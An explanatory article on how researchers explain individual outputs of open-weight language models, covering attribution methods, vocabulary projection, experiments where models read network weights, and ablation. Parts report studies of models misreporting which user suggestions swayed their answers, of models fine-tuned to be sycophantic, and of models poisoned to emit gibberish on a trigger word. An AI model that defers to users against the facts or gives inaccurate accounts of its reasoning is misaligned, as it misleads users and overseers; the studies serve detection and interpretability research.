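# Explaining individual decisions of open-weight language models by inspecting, editing and retraining their weights

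## What counts as explaining one decision of a language model?

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. A chatbot writes by picking one of those pieces, adding it to the text and running the model again. What the model computes depends on a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights using a large body of text, and they then stay fixed while the model runs. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for download, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and inspect or change any of its weights.

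That access alone does not explain why the model gave one answer and not another. Explaining a decision means finding out what would have had to be different for the answer to change. This could be the text the model received, its weights, or the material it was trained on. Researchers have separate methods for each, and much confusion comes from mistaking an answer about one for an answer about another.

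### From text to a next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. A convenient example is the small model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained so that they could take it apart in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It has four layers and about 67 million parameters. Commercial models are far larger but contain the same kinds of parts.

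Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The small model has a vocabulary of 50,277 of them. For each token in the input, it looks up a list of 768 numbers in a table of weights called the embedding. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at every position in the text and to which each later part adds something. If h stands for the running total at one position, every layer makes two additions (leaving out some rescaling):

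h ← h + attention(h, and the totals at earlier positions)

h ← h + MLP(h)

Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another. The model multiplies h by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and all earlier positions, and turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. It then mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by a fourth matrix, the output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Each layer of the small model has six attention heads, which do this in parallel.

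The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. One matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, a fixed function moves most negative values towards zero, and a second matrix reduces the result to 768 numbers. Each of the four layers has four attention matrices and two MLP matrices, making 24 matrices with about 28 million weights in total. Nearly all the remaining weights are in the embedding table.

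After the last layer, the model compares the total at the final position with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. The outcome of each comparison is a raw score, the logit, written z. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z of that token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Activations are all the numbers the model computes while processing an input, including queries, keys, values and running totals. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same. For example, the model uses the same 67 million weights to process "The princess lost" and "The prince lost", and only the activations differ.

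### "Her" rather than "his"

Given "The princess lost", the small model puts a probability of 0.586 on "her" as the next word. Given "The prince lost", it puts 0.512 on "his".

The question "Why did the model write 'her'?" needs to specify which word "her" is being compared with. The choice of "her" over "the" is a matter of grammar, because something made a possessive pronoun likely after the preceding verb, while the choice of "her" over "his" is a matter of gender. Bushnaq and colleagues found separate machinery for the two. One route carries information about female gender forward from "princess", and another raises the score of pronouns after verbs such as "lost". An account of only the verb route would be true, but it would not explain why the model chose "her" over "his".

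So it makes sense to define a decision contrastively, as one output on one input measured against a stated alternative output. The usual measure is the logit difference, the score of the actual output minus the score of the alternative. Both probabilities have the same sum underneath them, so it cancels when one divides them, which leaves

z(her) − z(his) = ln( p(her) / p(his) )

A positive logit difference means that the model favours "her" over "his". Anything that raises both pronouns' logits by the same amount cancels out, which suits a question about gender. The published probability of "her" is 0.586, so "his" can have at most 0.414, and the logit difference is at least ln(0.586/0.414), or about 0.35. The true value is probably much higher, since many other words share the remaining 0.414.

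Answers longer than one token can be compared as wholes, by adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens, or only at the tokens where they diverge ("approve" against "refuse", say). Chatbots also commonly draw the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. If sampled this way, the small model would write something other than "her" about four times in ten. Inspecting the weights can explain these probabilities, but not why a particular draw produced one token rather than another.

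### Three questions inside one "why"

In the standard notation, f(x; θ) is the output of a model on input x, where θ stands for all the weights together and f for the fixed recipe that combines them with the input. The weights have an origin of their own, which can be written

θ = A(D, s)

Here A is the training procedure, D is the training data, and s is the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Substituting one expression into the other gives f(x; A(D, s)), which an investigator can change in three places.

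| What changes | Comparison | Applied to "her" and "his" | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | f(x; θ) with f(x′; θ) | Put "prince" in place of "princess" | Permission to run the model |
| The weights | f(x; θ) with f(x; θ′) | Keep the sentence, remove or alter chosen weights | The weights |
| The training data | f(x; A(D, s)) with f(x; A(D′, s)) | Train again without some of the texts | The data, the training code, the seed and enough computing power |

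Each comparison has its own research community. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the three areas of research feature attribution, component attribution and data attribution. They argue that the three differ mainly in perspective, because all of them rely on the same few techniques: changing something and observing the output, computing gradients, or fitting a simple linear approximation. They seem to be right about the techniques, but an answer from one kind of attribution still can't replace an answer from another.

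The princess sentence shows why, because three explanations of the model's preference for "her" could all be true at once. In the input, the explanation is the word "princess", since replacing it with "prince" makes the model prefer "his". In the weights, part of the explanation is a single simple piece of one matrix in the last layer, since removing that piece also makes "his" the top prediction, with the sentence unchanged. In the training data, the explanation may be thousands of sentences in which "her" follows a mention of a woman or girl. Nobody has tested this on this model, but leaving out any one document with such sentences would probably change nothing, while leaving out all of them might change a lot.

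We also can't work out one of these answers from another. We can know that "princess" mattered without knowing where in the network it mattered, and two models that respond to the swap in the same way may do so with quite different weights. Even if we know which weights mattered, we still can't tell from them whether training on fairy tales or on news about royal families shaped them.

The data question is also ambiguous because the same data can produce different weights when training runs use different seeds. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes how one specific trained model would have turned out with different data from how a new model trained from scratch on that data would behave on average. Most data attribution methods address the average. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the output as a distribution over possible training runs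 and note that some training examples change this distribution drastically without necessarily moving its mean. Suppose that removing certain texts left the average preference for "her" unchanged but made it vary far more between runs. A method that reports averages would show no effect, even though in some runs the model would now write "his". Someone asking about the model they downloaded wants the answer for that model's seed, which is harder to get.

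### Open weights, closed data

Someone who can only send text to a hosted model can test the input question, but often only roughly, because the company running it may add hidden instructions or replace the model without notice. An investigator who downloads the weights avoids these problems, sees the exact logits, and can repeat a run as often as necessary. They can also test the weights question by deleting or altering any part of the network.

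An outsider cannot answer the data question if the developer has published only the weights. They can still train the downloaded model further on new text, but this shows only how new text affects a finished model. Directly testing how the original text affected the model during training requires the original data and the training code, and also the seed if the question is about one specific model. "Open" is used loosely for both kinds of release, and the difference determines which explanations an outsider can check. The small model above is close to fully open. Its training text comes from The Pile, a well-known public collection, and its makers released the code they used to analyze it. Retraining it is also affordable. Even with a complete release, most people could not afford to retrain a model thousands of times larger.

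### What European law asks for

European law leans towards the input question. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025), after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Paragraph 59 of the judgment, which Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* discusses, rejects both a complex mathematical formula and a detailed description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible. Providing a model's billions of weights would presumably fail for the same reason. The person must be able to understand the procedures and principles actually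 applied, and the Court pointed to the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change it. But the same amendment postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, so the right will probably cover few decisions before then. Systems already on the market by that date mostly come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

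### Why the reason has to be reconstructed

A language model's weights contain no equivalent of the line in a bank's older credit software that might refuse applicants below a certain income, which an auditor could find. Training starts from random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to make the current batch of text more probable. These changes accumulate in the same numbers, and training leaves no record of which sentence changed which number. The finished file labels its matrices by position ("layer 3, attention output"), not by function. Bushnaq and colleagues observe that a network's parameters amount to one long vector with no obvious division into parts. Researchers need to find a sensible division before they can ask what the parts do, and finding one is itself a research problem.

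Asking the model "why did you write that?" would take much less work, but its reply is another output of f, computed from a new input that includes the earlier answer. Learning to predict text trains a model to produce the sort of reason that people give, but doesn't tie that reason to the computation that produced the earlier answer. The reply may still be correct, and researchers can measure how often it is.

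Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models correctly report which information in their input influenced an answer. They gave eleven frontier models short factual questions together with an answer suggested by the user, and told the models to end each reply with a line naming the information they had relied on. Then they removed the suggestion and asked each question four more times. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it and gave the same answer in at most one of the four reruns. They counted it as non-influential if the model had not adopted it, or if the model gave the same answer in at least three reruns. They excluded cases in between. The score, balanced accuracy, is the average of two rates: how often a model names influential suggestions, and how often it leaves out non-influential ones. Guessing and always writing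 "none" both score 0.50.

The eleven models' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. Nine of them credited the suggestion in only 1 to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. The other two credited suggestions more often, but were not much better at distinguishing influential suggestions from non-influential ones. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions and 65% of non-influential ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.53. GPT-5.5 credited 55% and 23%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.66.

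The researchers fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, each on its own replies, rewriting only the final line to agree with the removal test. This raised balanced accuracy from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90. They also tried scrambling the labels for one model, and the gain vanished, so the improvement did not come from learning the format.

Those figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. A crude rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree scores 0.76 to 0.89 without consulting the model, because models seldom arrive at a wrong suggested answer on their own. The rule is useless for the harder cases, where every answer agrees with the suggestion. On those cases, three of the trained models reached 0.74 to 0.82 on the main test set, up from 0.49 to 0.68. The skill also transfers unevenly. For notes placed in the system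 prompt (the operator's standing instructions), one model improved by 0.01.

Where the acknowledgment appears matters too. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to admit the influence in its written-out reasoning. It scored 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final answer, so the user, who saw only the final answer, learned nothing. Cheah, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, propose reinforcement learning instead, with a reward for explanations that mention a factor exactly when changing that factor changes the decision. When Zhou and colleagues tried a reduced version of this reward, scores stayed at chance, but they had left out parts of the original set-up and drew no conclusion about the method.

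All of this concerns the input, so a model could pass the removal test every time and still provide no information about which weights produced its answer or which texts shaped those weights. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of what happens inside a model. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a copy of it to describe the kind of text that activates a given direction in the original's residual stream. They took the correct answers from labels that other researchers had already attached to such directions with automated tools.

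A judge model scored the copy's descriptions of 1,550 directions held back from training at 76 out of 100 for similarity to those labels. Copying the label of the most similar known direction scored 58.5, and prompting the model without any fine-tuning scored 40. A related model with 70 billion parameters scored 74, slightly worse than the copy, even after extra training to align its activations with the smaller model's. Li and colleagues read this as partial evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can describe itself better than other models can. However, the older Llama-3-8B scored 77 on the same test, so a closely related model seems to do about as well as the model itself.

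They ran similar experiments in which the explainer had to predict how replacing an activation or deleting part of the input would affect an answer. In every case, the training data came from interventions and measurements the researchers had already made on the target model. Training a model this way may make it less work to produce many explanations, but someone still has to examine the target model's internals first to find out what a correct explanation would be.

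## Can the reason be read from the weights alone?

Part of the reason can be read from the weights alone. Without running the model, anyone who has the weights can multiply the matrices together to find which words an attention head tends to attend to and which next words it then favours. Since November 2026 there has also been good evidence that general-purpose language models can do some of this reading themselves, from weights printed as text. But none of this work has produced the reason for a particular output, and part of the difficulty would remain no matter how well a person or model could read weights.

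### Multiplying matrices instead of running the model

An attention head only ever uses its query, key, value and output matrices (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O) in pairs. Leaving out a scaling constant and any information about word order, the score that position i gives to position j is

score(i, j) = (W_Q hᵢ) · (W_K hⱼ) = hᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) hⱼ

If aᵢⱼ stands for the proportions that the head computes from these scores, it adds this to the residual stream at position i:

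Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) hⱼ

Anyone can compute an attention head's products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V from the published weights alone. The first, called the query-key (QK) circuit, governs where the head attends. The second, called the output-value (OV) circuit, governs what the head adds when it attends there.

Vocabulary projection describes an attention head's OV circuit by its effect on words. It multiplies the embedding of a word s by W_O W_V, then takes the dot product of the result with the output vector of every word t. Each dot product is the amount by which the head would raise or lower the logit of t if it attended only to s.

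Suppose the residual stream has three numbers, for female, male and verb, in that order. The embedding of "princess" is (1, 0, 0), "prince" is (0, 1, 0) and "lost" is (0, 0, 1), while "the" and "and" are all zeros. The output vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "her" and (0, 1, 0) for "his". In one attention head, each query, key and value is a single number, computed with W_Q = (0, 0, 2), W_K = (1.5, 1.5, 0) and W_V = (1, −1, 0). The head's output matrix multiplies the value by (0.5, −0.5, 0).

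The query at "lost" is 2 and the key at "princess" is 1.5, so the score is 3. The value at "princess" is 1, so the head would add (0.5, −0.5, 0), which raises "her" by 0.5 and lowers "his" by 0.5.

| Word attended to | Score from "lost" (QK) | Effect on "her" (OV) | Effect on "his" (OV) | Effect on logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| princess | 3 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| prince | 3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
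| the, and, lost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So this head attends from verbs back to royalty and favours the pronoun of the same gender. We need the whole sentence to calculate its effect in "The princess lost", because the proportions depend on every word. The three scores are 0, 3 and 0, which gives "princess" a proportion of e³/(e³ + 2), or 0.91. The head therefore adds about 0.91 to the logit difference between "her" and "his".

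Real heads are rarely this clean. The table is also exact only for the first layer, where the running total at "princess" is still the embedding of "princess". In higher layers, that total includes everything the earlier layers added. Later layers can also reuse or cancel what a head writes before it reaches the logits.

### What makes large models hard to read

Vocabulary projection also works on an MLP. In Bushnaq and colleagues' small model, the MLP in one layer has 3,072 hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron has 768 input weights, which control when it is active, and 768 output weights, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. Comparing the output weights with the vocabulary gives a list of the words the neuron promotes.

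Reading the reason from the weights alone is difficult because a neuron's activity is a nonlinear function of its input. Suppose the toy model has a neuron that sets negative totals to zero, with input weights (1, 0, 1), a constant of −1.2 and output weights (0.8, 0, 0). The output weights show that the neuron can only raise "her", but whether it does so depends on the input. In "The princess lost", the residual stream at "lost" is about (0.45, −0.45, 1) after the attention head has acted, so the neuron's total is 0.25 and it raises "her" by 0.2. In "The prince lost", the total is −0.65 and the neuron adds nothing. Increasing its output weight would therefore affect the first sentence but not the second. The small model has 12,288 such neurons, and the later ones depend on the outputs of the earlier ones.

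Models also seem to represent many more features than they have neurons, by spreading each feature over several neurons and using each neuron for several features. Researchers call this superposition. For example, two neurons can hold three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, comparing the neurons' activity with the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negatives to zero leaves only the first feature. If all three are present, they cancel and both neurons are at zero. Superposition therefore works well only when the features rarely occur together. It also prevents someone reading the weights from giving the first neuron a single meaning, because that neuron takes part in all three features and any weight leading out of it affects all three.

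The position of a neuron carries no information either. Swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with their input and output weights, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 3,072 neurons has 3,072! equivalent orderings. Finding a gender neuron in one model therefore doesn't tell an investigator where to look for it in another model that started from a different seed. Similarly, doubling an attention head's W_Q and halving its W_K changes every non-zero number in both matrices but not their product, which is one reason to read the product instead of the separate matrices.

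### Handing the job to a language model

All this makes reading weights slow and tedious for people. Earlier work trained models specifically to interpret weights. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025), for instance, trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without training it for the task. They printed the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked Astra what the networks had learned to do.

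Four of the networks had learned, by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a small grid. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the prompt, which ruled out code and even a calculator. Astra named all four games, including Breakout from 17,253 weights with 99% confidence. It also named the shape each of three small image generators draws.

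Astra did worse on an actual language model. The researchers fine-tuned pairs of models from Gemma 3 270M, a small open-weight model from Google, so that one of each pair was sycophantic, meaning that it deferred to the user's suggestions. From the weights alone, Astra failed to pick the sycophantic model in all four attempts. It picked correctly in all three pairs once the researchers let it see attention patterns on texts it chose, but those patterns are activations, not weights. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that random guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight.

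The post's title refers to models that "natively" read weights, which covers several different set-ups. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, sorted the experiments by the tools Astra could use. Astra read the raw numbers without tools only in the experiments on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, including the much-discussed edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B, it wrote Python programs to analyze the weights. This is a reasonable way to study a model, and people do it too, but success with Python on a large model doesn't show that Astra could read the same model unaided.

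### Did the layout give the answers away?

Goedecke (2026) argued in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a person could have named the games too. Each first-layer weight belongs to a known cell of the grid, and the prompt labelled the input channels with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". Three lines of Python can measure the overall size of the weights leaving each cell. A heatmap of these sizes shows Breakout's paddle as a row along the bottom and the layout of Pac-Man's maze. Maier made a similar point about the image generators, whose last layer maps directly onto pixels.

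The heatmap is a by-product of training. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that an input cell that is never active receives no adjustments and keeps its small starting weights. Astra has also made out a picture in a flat list of numbers in another study. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave it the raw colour values of an image without its dimensions, and it correctly guessed the jack of spades.

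Goworek and colleagues tested the critics' case with two experiments. They first repeated the original experiment, and both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the game in 12 of 12 runs. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so the channel labels and the size of the network were not enough to identify the game. But shuffling also destroys the heatmap, so the result doesn't show whether the models read the heatmap or worked out how the network plays.

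Their second experiment does better at that because it used three games that were not in the original study. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it with the "no-op" action. Astra recovered the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier network, trained for less time, used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. It is hard to see how it could have guessed them. However, it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and mistook the hitting action for one that the player avoids. In another game, the player is an asteroid that has to dodge bullets from a ship. Astra described the movement almost exactly, but it called the game Frogger every time and never worked out that the ship fires the bullets. It inferred a mechanic that the layout doesn't show only in the third game, and in only one of the three runs.

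*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) removed the grid. Kundu repeated Takehi and colleagues' experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the grading rules in advance, and trained new networks for most of the experiments. Four of these networks, all with the same dimensions, played Atari games using the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input. The prompt did not label the bytes. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right every time on Pong and Freeway, four times out of five on Breakout, and never on Ms. Pac-Man.

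For Pong and Breakout, Claude found the bytes with unusually large weights and matched them to memory maps it had learned in training. It also found such bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but recalled no map that fitted them. As Kundu says, Claude found the bytes by reading the weights but named them from recall. Kundu also tested copies of the networks with the hidden neurons reordered, and Claude was right in 6 of 8 attempts. Reordering leaves each input's weights on the same line of the prompt, and Kundu considers this control close to trivial.

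The layout can't explain Kundu's results on copying heads. When "A" appears again after an earlier "AB", a copying head attends to the earlier "B" and helps the model predict it. Kundu trained three transformers that read text one character at a time, then removed the layers that connect the numbers to particular characters. Kundu had already measured which of each model's 24 heads copied by running the complete models. Claude could compute with the weights in Python but could not run any layer. In all 15 runs, Claude's list of copying heads included the one Kundu had measured.

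Claude produced its lists by multiplying QK and OV matrices and checking which heads in different layers fitted together. Elhage and colleagues published this method in 2021, and the prompt never mentioned it. For two of the three models, the lists usually included a few heads that copied only weakly. Claude also missed one model's strongest previous-token head (a head that attends to the character just before) in all five runs, because it assumed that such heads must be in the first layer. Even so, Claude did read circuits from the weights without running the model, and Kundu checked the results against measurements of the running model.

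The critics seem to be right about most of the game and shape results, which show that a model can read an input or output layer, but they are wrong if they mean that models can read nothing else.

Single runs on these tasks can mislead in either direction. Willison tried three of the original prompts on Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model that runs on a laptop, and it named all three games. When Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 132 times, it was right in 50 runs (38%). When given shuffled weights, it was right in 17 of 116 runs (15%), so it was getting some information from the weights, but much less than Willison's three successes suggest.

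### Default answers

Kundu's prompts always allowed "untrained" as an answer, and Claude correctly gave it for all 10 untrained networks, so it did not invent a task for every set of numbers. But when it had to name the data or task a network had been trained on, it often gave the most common answer for networks of that kind.

The character-level models were trained on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, and English. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, so its perfect score on the English model isn't evidence that it could recognize English training data. It measured the approximate number of different characters each model used, which was clearly higher for Python, but then explained this useful clue away. For the image generators, it described handwritten digits in 11 of 21 runs, including every run on the network that draws circles.

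Kundu also tried to disguise networks for four standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole, by adding unused inputs and outputs until all four had the same dimensions. In the first version, these were the usual dimensions for one of the four tasks, landing a spacecraft, and Claude gave that answer in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu then chose new dimensions, but they matched a task from another software library, and Claude named that task in 21 of 28 attempts. The other 7 responses were all correct, and they were the only ones that mentioned unused inputs. Claude could evidently read these networks when it considered that some inputs might be unused, but it usually relied on the dimensions instead.

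Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found the same habit in Claude Opus 5.5 when it was given the weights of image classifiers as text and had no tools. Each classifier had about 125,000 weights. One classified photos from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection. Claude identified two groups of outputs in the last layer, which correspond to vehicles and animals, and used this grouping to name the classes.

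Ahmed then renumbered the outputs without changing what the network computed. Claude found the same two groups in their new positions but still named the classes in the standard CIFAR-10 order, so it mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. If it had followed the weights from the image to the output, the numbering would not have mattered.

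Another of Ahmed's networks classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude correctly found that a feature for dark green pointed to the output for trees, but it named that output "frog" and was 70% confident that the network classified animal photos. Ahmed ran most conditions only once, and following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be beyond any reader. Still, the pattern agrees with Kundu's in that the arithmetic is often right but the meaning given to it comes from memory.

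A fluent explanation of a decision can combine correct numbers with the wrong meaning. Stated confidence is only a partial guide to whether an answer is right. In Kundu's Atari experiment it averaged 0.71 on right answers and 0.23 on wrong ones, but in the first version of the control tasks it was about 0.82 on wrong answers, no lower than on right ones.

### Picking out the bad model

Claude picked the sycophantic model from weights alone in 6 of 6 runs in Kundu's experiment, which looks like a clear improvement on Astra's 0 of 4. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of Gemma 3 270M models on questions that came with an answer suggested by the user. Both models in a pair saw the same questions in the same order, but one learned to give the correct answer and the other the suggested one.

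Claude used vocabulary projection, which was possible because Kundu had provided the embedding table and the vocabulary. For each attention head, Claude computed how strongly the OV circuit copies answer labels such as "A" or "3", compared with random tokens. Late heads in one model copied labels much more strongly, so Claude judged that model to be the sycophant.

Six correct choices out of six is weaker evidence than it appears, because there were only three pairs and both runs on each pair gave the same head. The result is closer to three correct choices out of three, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The task was also easy for this method, because half the training data used answer labels and the sycophantic model only had to copy the user's suggestion.

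The heads that Claude named are more informative about single decisions. Kundu checked them on 200 new prompts by measuring each head's attention to the user's suggestion. To pass, a head's attention had to be at least 0.10 higher in the sycophantic model than in the honest one, and at least twice as high. All six answers from weights alone failed, because the heads' attention was only about 0.08 in the sycophantic model and 0.01 to 0.03 in the honest one. When Claude could also look at attention patterns, it named different heads, several layers earlier, and all six answers passed.

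The failed answers may still be right, because they were claims about what the heads copy, and the test measured where the heads attend. Kundu did not remove the heads to see whether the model's answers changed. But a head that would copy a label if it attended to one may not be the head that brought the user's suggestion into the model's answer, and Claude could not tell from the OV circuit whether it was.

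Goworek and colleagues gave Astra a harder problem, which was to identify which of two 190-million-parameter language models had been poisoned to write gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared. Astra could read the weights as text but could not run any code. It picked the right model in all 10 runs when the poison had been part of training from the start. When the poison was added later, it was right in 7 of 10 runs, which is not clearly better than chance.

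Astra never found the trigger. In the first case, it mistook a few rarely used tokens for the trigger because their embeddings looked trained in one model and untouched in the other. The difference probably came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. In the second case, it usually concluded, wrongly, that the poisoned model had learned to stop writing early. So Astra could often tell that something was odd about a model, but it was wrong about what the model would do.

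### Reading with code and a few runs

Better tools raise the scores considerably. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) tested Astra on 210 tasks that involve building, changing or analyzing small networks. Astra could write programs and run a network up to 50 times, but could not train anything. It passed 1,218 of 1,461 instances, or 83%. The researchers left out another 149 failed instances because nobody had shown that a permitted method could solve them. Including those would lower the pass rate to 76%.

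Astra passed all 448 instances in which the weights alone determine the answer. It passed 514 of the 742 instances in which the answer depends on how a network behaves on real data that Astra did not have, such as withheld photographs.

The 186 instances that the benchmark classifies as reading show the same division. One such task is to find the largest output that a six-layer network can produce within a given range of inputs, and an input that produces it. Astra passed all 40 instances that depended on the weights alone, all 20 that also came with a statistical description of the inputs, and only 65 of the 126 that depended on unseen data.

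Missing information doesn't fully explain that gap. The researchers counted a miss as a failure only if they had a permitted solution that passed the same instance, and in the failures they analyzed, Astra relied on false assumptions without checking them. The newer Astra 6.2 did much better on some of the hardest tasks. Other models are further from a perfect score. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) is a benchmark on open language models where 0 is a baseline and 100 is perfect. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.1 for reading and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 53.0.

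### From a tendency to one decision

Future models will presumably read weights better than these do, and within a year they may no longer make some of the errors above. But even a perfect reader would need the input to explain a decision. In the invented example, if the input is instead "The princess and the prince lost", the attention head's scores from "lost" are 3 for "princess", 3 for "prince" and 0 for the other four words. Each noun gets a proportion of e³/(2e³ + 4), or 0.45. The head adds 0.45 to the logit difference for the princess and subtracts 0.45 for the prince, so it contributes nothing to the choice between "her" and "his". The neuron that raised "her" in the first sentence is now inactive, because its total is −0.2.

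The weights are the same for both sentences, so anything that can be read from them alone is also the same. The head tends to favour the pronoun of the matching gender, but that tendency helps to explain the decision only in the first sentence. The weights and the sentence together completely determine the model's probabilities, but working out how they combine requires computing the activations, which means running the model.

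## Which weights did the model use for one output?

The simplest way to find out whether an output depended on a weight is to set the weight to zero and run the model again on the same input, which is called ablation. Groups of weights can be ablated too, but choosing the group is difficult because weights can compensate for each other or cancel each other out, and there are too many combinations to test. Current methods therefore split the weight matrices into simpler pieces and search for the combinations that matter. For the small model's choice of "her", these methods produced one explanation with six pieces and another with 150. The six-piece explanation leaves out most of what the model does.

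### Removing one weight

Let m be the logit difference on one input and w the weight in question. The effect of removing w is

effect = m(with w set to 0) − m(with w unchanged)

Measuring this takes one run per weight, so testing the 28 million weights in the small model's 24 matrices would take 28 million runs for a single sentence. A cheaper option is to use the gradient ∂m/∂w, the rate at which m changes when w changes slightly. Standard training software computes the gradients for all weights together, at the cost of a few runs. If m kept changing at the same rate until w reached zero, the effect would be

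effect ≈ −w × ∂m/∂w

This is a first-order estimate, so it treats m as a straight line. The invented model from the previous section shows what can go wrong. In "The princess lost", its attention head carries gender from "princess" to "lost", and its neuron then adds a little to "her", giving a logit difference of 1.11.

| Weight set to zero | True effect on the logit difference | First-order estimate |
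|---|---|---|
| The neuron's output weight for "her" (0.8) | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| The neuron's input weight for verbs (1) | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| The head's query weight for verbs (2) | −0.78 | −0.35 |

The estimate is exact for the output weight because the logit difference changes linearly with that weight. It is four times too large for the neuron's input weight. Removing that weight lowers the neuron's total from 0.25 to −0.75, but only the drop from 0.25 to zero affects the logit difference, and the estimate includes the whole drop.

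For the query weight, the estimate is less than half the true effect. "Princess" already gets 91% of the head's attention, so a small change in the weight makes little difference, but removing the weight spreads the attention evenly over all three words. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that gradients systematically underestimate effects that pass through an attention head in this state. First-order estimates are still reasonable for making a shortlist, as long as someone then removes the shortlisted weights and measures the effect.

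### Backups and cancellations

Removing one weight at a time can give misleading results, even if each effect is measured exactly. Suppose a model's output is min(1, a + b), where the weights a and b both equal 1. Setting either weight to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. Testing the weights separately would suggest that the output depends on neither of them. The first-order estimates are also zero, because a small change in either weight leaves the sum above 1.

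Removing weights together can be just as misleading. If the output is 1 + a − b and both weights again equal 1, removing a changes the output from 1 to 0, and removing b changes it from 1 to 2. Removing both leaves it at 1, so someone who only tried removing the pair would conclude that neither weight mattered.

Testing every combination of weights is impractical, because even 20 weights have about a million combinations. Single weights are also poor units to study in an ordinary network, because superposition makes each one take part in many unrelated computations. An investigator needs better units and a way to find the important combinations without testing them all.

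### Splitting a matrix into pieces

A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind of matrix. It has the form u vᵀ, where u and v are vectors. It takes the dot product of its input with v and outputs u multiplied by the result. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, but there are many ways to write the sum. Take the 2 × 2 matrix that returns its input unchanged:

(1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ

½(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + ½(1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ

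Both lines add up to that matrix. Suppose that only one of the two input numbers is ever non-zero at a time. Each input then needs only one piece of the upper split, because the other piece outputs zero, but it needs both pieces of the lower split. The weights alone give no reason to prefer either split, but these inputs give a reason to prefer the upper one.

Parameter decomposition methods use this idea to choose among splits. They learn pieces that add up to the model's weights, so that any one input needs as few of them as possible. The earliest, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), had three practical problems. Each piece was as large as the whole network, so a hundred pieces took a hundred times the memory. The user had to set in advance how many pieces an input needed. APD also used gradients to estimate which pieces those were, which led to the errors described above.

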